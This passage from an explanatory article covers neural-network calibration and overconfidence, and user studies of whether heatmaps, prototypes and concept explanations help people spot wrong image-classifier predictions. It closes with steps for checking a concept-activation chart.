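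Less extreme images also got high confidence. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 95% confidence on its own test images, 80% on house numbers and 83% on smoothed noise. Hein and colleagues then trained a network to give all classes equal probability on noise, including noise altered to raise its confidence. Average confidence fell to 10% on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, and to 26% on house numbers. It stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training images. ReAct's limit on the last activations would stop the logits from growing indefinitely, but it too can leave confidence high if the activations stay below the limit.

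### Overconfidence is not universal

Guo and colleagues suggest how training could produce overconfidence on familiar images. Once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can still lower its loss by raising the probabilities of the correct classes, without learning new concepts. For example, doubling the final weights and constants would double the dog photograph's logits and raise its confidence from 0.84 to 0.98 without changing the hidden activations. In their experiments, calibration was worse in larger networks, in networks with batch normalisation and in those with weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown that these were the causes.

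According to Hekler and colleagues, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the best networks of its time, including vision transformers, were better calibrated than their predecessors. The paper also compares networks after temperature scaling, because differences in overall confidence can hide other differences in calibration.

Temperature scaling corrected most of the underconfidence that Hekler and colleagues found in still newer networks. It lowered ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016, and an older vision transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021. A viewer who discounted ConvNeXt's original confidence, assuming that all classifiers are overconfident, would have increased the error.

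Unfamiliar conditions tend to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which can partly offset underconfidence. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs of the same classes, the calibration error of the newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. For the same reason, a temperature chosen on ordinary images can make calibration worse on unfamiliar ones. On the most heavily corrupted photographs, temperature scaling raised the calibration error of EVA, one of the newer networks, by 0.034.

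The findings from ImageNet also don't hold for every kind of image. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the designs were old or new. Overconfidence is still common in other kinds of model. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found it in every general-purpose image-and-text model tested on medical questions, and larger models were no better.

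### Can people tell right predictions from wrong ones?

A classifier's confidence can be wrong in either direction. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test of whether people notice something odd in a picture of an image classifier's workings when this happens. It recruited 950 people online for 19 studies of two kinds of explanation. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to patches from training images. None of the four shows concepts layer by layer.

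In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The class names were hidden so they had to rely on the explanation.

| Explanation | Images | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
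| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions in every study. If a bird classifier is right 80% of the time and a user keeps only the predictions that look convincing with Grad-CAM, the user would keep 58 right and 13 wrong predictions out of every 100. This would raise the share of correct predictions only from 80% to 81%.

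In a second task, people saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly 71% of the time when the classifier was right. When it was wrong, which is when people most needed help, they chose correctly only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing.

BagNet adds up each class's heatmap and predicts the class with the highest sum, so participants could in principle find its prediction by picking the most active heatmap. On ImageNet, they identified it for 47% of the right predictions and 34% of the wrong ones, compared with 25% for guessing. People reading activation charts may likewise be unable to judge by eye which of several patterns has the most activation, even when that total decides the label.

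*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* asked people to rate vague qualities on too fine a scale and hid the activation values that prototype methods use. These are fair criticisms of the prototype studies, but they don't explain the similar results for heatmaps. *EPIC* (2025) tested a newer prototype method in a similar way and also found that people recognised correct predictions better than chance but struggled to identify incorrect ones.

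Explanations can raise viewers' trust more easily than they can improve viewers' judgement. In *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) asked 11 graduate students to rank four explanations of the same prediction by how much trust they inspired. Their own method, which merges small image regions into larger ones and shows how much each contributes, had an average rank of 3.5 on ImageNet, where 4 was best. But every prediction in this test was correct, so an explanation that made people trust any prediction would have done just as well. The method also doesn't show what happens at each layer of the network.

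The same students saw explanations of two predictions from each of two networks and tried to pick the more accurate network. For ImageNet, the weaker network was a copy of the stronger one with 0.8% of its weights shuffled, which lowered accuracy from 42.8% to 32.3%. Students did better than guessing only with the hierarchical method, though its lead over the other methods was not statistically significant. Choosing the better network is also a different task from finding one network's errors.

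### Do pictures of concepts work better?

Concept pictures have helped people predict what a classifier will do. In the usefulness study for *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues recruited people online and gave them three short training sessions. In each one, participants saw five images with the classifier's label and an explanation, then predicted its labels for seven new images without explanations. These are their average scores over the three sessions:

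| Task | No explanation | Grad-CAM | *CRAFT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 82% | 94% |
| Types of leaf | 75% | 83% | 86% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 54% | 52% |

The classifier in the husky and wolf task had a known bias, and *CRAFT* was very good at revealing it. Fel and colleagues included the fox task as a test of complicated failures, and no method clearly helped with it. The fox task was the closest to finding errors in an ordinary classifier. Participants also predicted labels rather than judging whether the labels were correct, and *CRAFT*'s concepts came from a single layer.

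A viewer may see the relevant concept and still not recognise a problem. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people the decisions of a simulated AI that judged whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision came with five images that supposedly activated the AI similarly. If all five had the same background as the original photograph, this suggested that the AI was relying on the irrelevant background.

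Participants rated the AI's performance at 55.0 out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only five of the 59 clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred the same background. An instruction video had warned them that too much similarity might mean the AI would fail on other images. Similarly, if a chart showed "grass" as strongly active for a dog, a viewer might take it as a sign of a thorough classifier.

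Concept bottleneck models, which compute the label from the listed concepts alone, provide more encouraging evidence. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 people judged predictions about defects in manufactured products. A response counted as misleading if the person found the explanation helpful but misjudged the prediction. The concept-based method had the lowest share of misleading responses among the three methods compared, at 3.1%. However, this share depends on how often each model is wrong. If people liked every explanation and accepted every prediction, a model that was right 97% of the time would also have a misleading share of 3%.

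Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, avoided this difficulty by fixing the model's accuracy. Each of their 705 participants classified ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong. One study used legitimate and fraudulent emails, and the other photographs of two sparrow species. Some participants worked without the model, some saw its label, some also saw which of six concepts it had detected, and the rest could also change those concepts and see the effect on the label.

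For emails, people were right 76% of the time alone, 81% with the label, and 83% with the concepts, whether or not they could change the concepts. The three groups with help did not differ significantly. But when the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. This is direct evidence that showing concepts can help people catch errors, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047) and the result is for text, not images.

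Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that concepts improved accuracy only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people actively changed them. A sparrow's striped chest is easier to identify than an unnamed latent. Unlike a chart of an ordinary classifier's hidden layers, their display also had only six concepts, each marked as detected or not, and those six fully determined the label.

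Other studies test only whether people can recognise concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues asked 41 people to match a highlighted image region to one of five concepts. The participants were right 70% of the time with the new method, and 43% and 31% of the time with two older ones. *FaCT* (2025) comes closest to testing pictures from different layers. It showed 38 people concepts from early and late layers of one network, but asked them how interpretable the concepts were, not whether a prediction was right. No published study seems to have shown people the layer-by-layer concept activations behind individual predictions and measured how well they identified the wrong predictions.

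### Reading one picture

Until someone runs that study, a viewer's impression of a chart needs checking against measurements. For the dog photograph, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Compare it with reference images.** Run other photographs that the classifier labelled "dog" through the same layers, including some that it labelled wrongly with similar confidence. If the wrong predictions have the same pattern, the pattern is no reason to trust this one.
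2. **Check the dictionary.** Rebuild the layer from the charted concepts alone and run the rest of the network. If the confidence changes from 0.84 to 0.42, the chart is missing something that matters. Repeat the chart with a dictionary of another size to see whether a concentrated pattern remains concentrated.
3. **Intervene.** Remove the strongest concepts, first one at a time and then together, and compare the effect with removing other concepts that are equally active. Measure the gap between the dog logit and its closest rival, since a concept can affect the confidence through either one.
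4. **Consult a calibrated score.** Choose the temperature on held-out images like those the classifier will meet in use, and check separately whether the photograph is unfamiliar. If the calibrated confidence is 0.63, about 63 of every 100 such predictions should be right, whether the chart shows one strong concept or ten weak ones.
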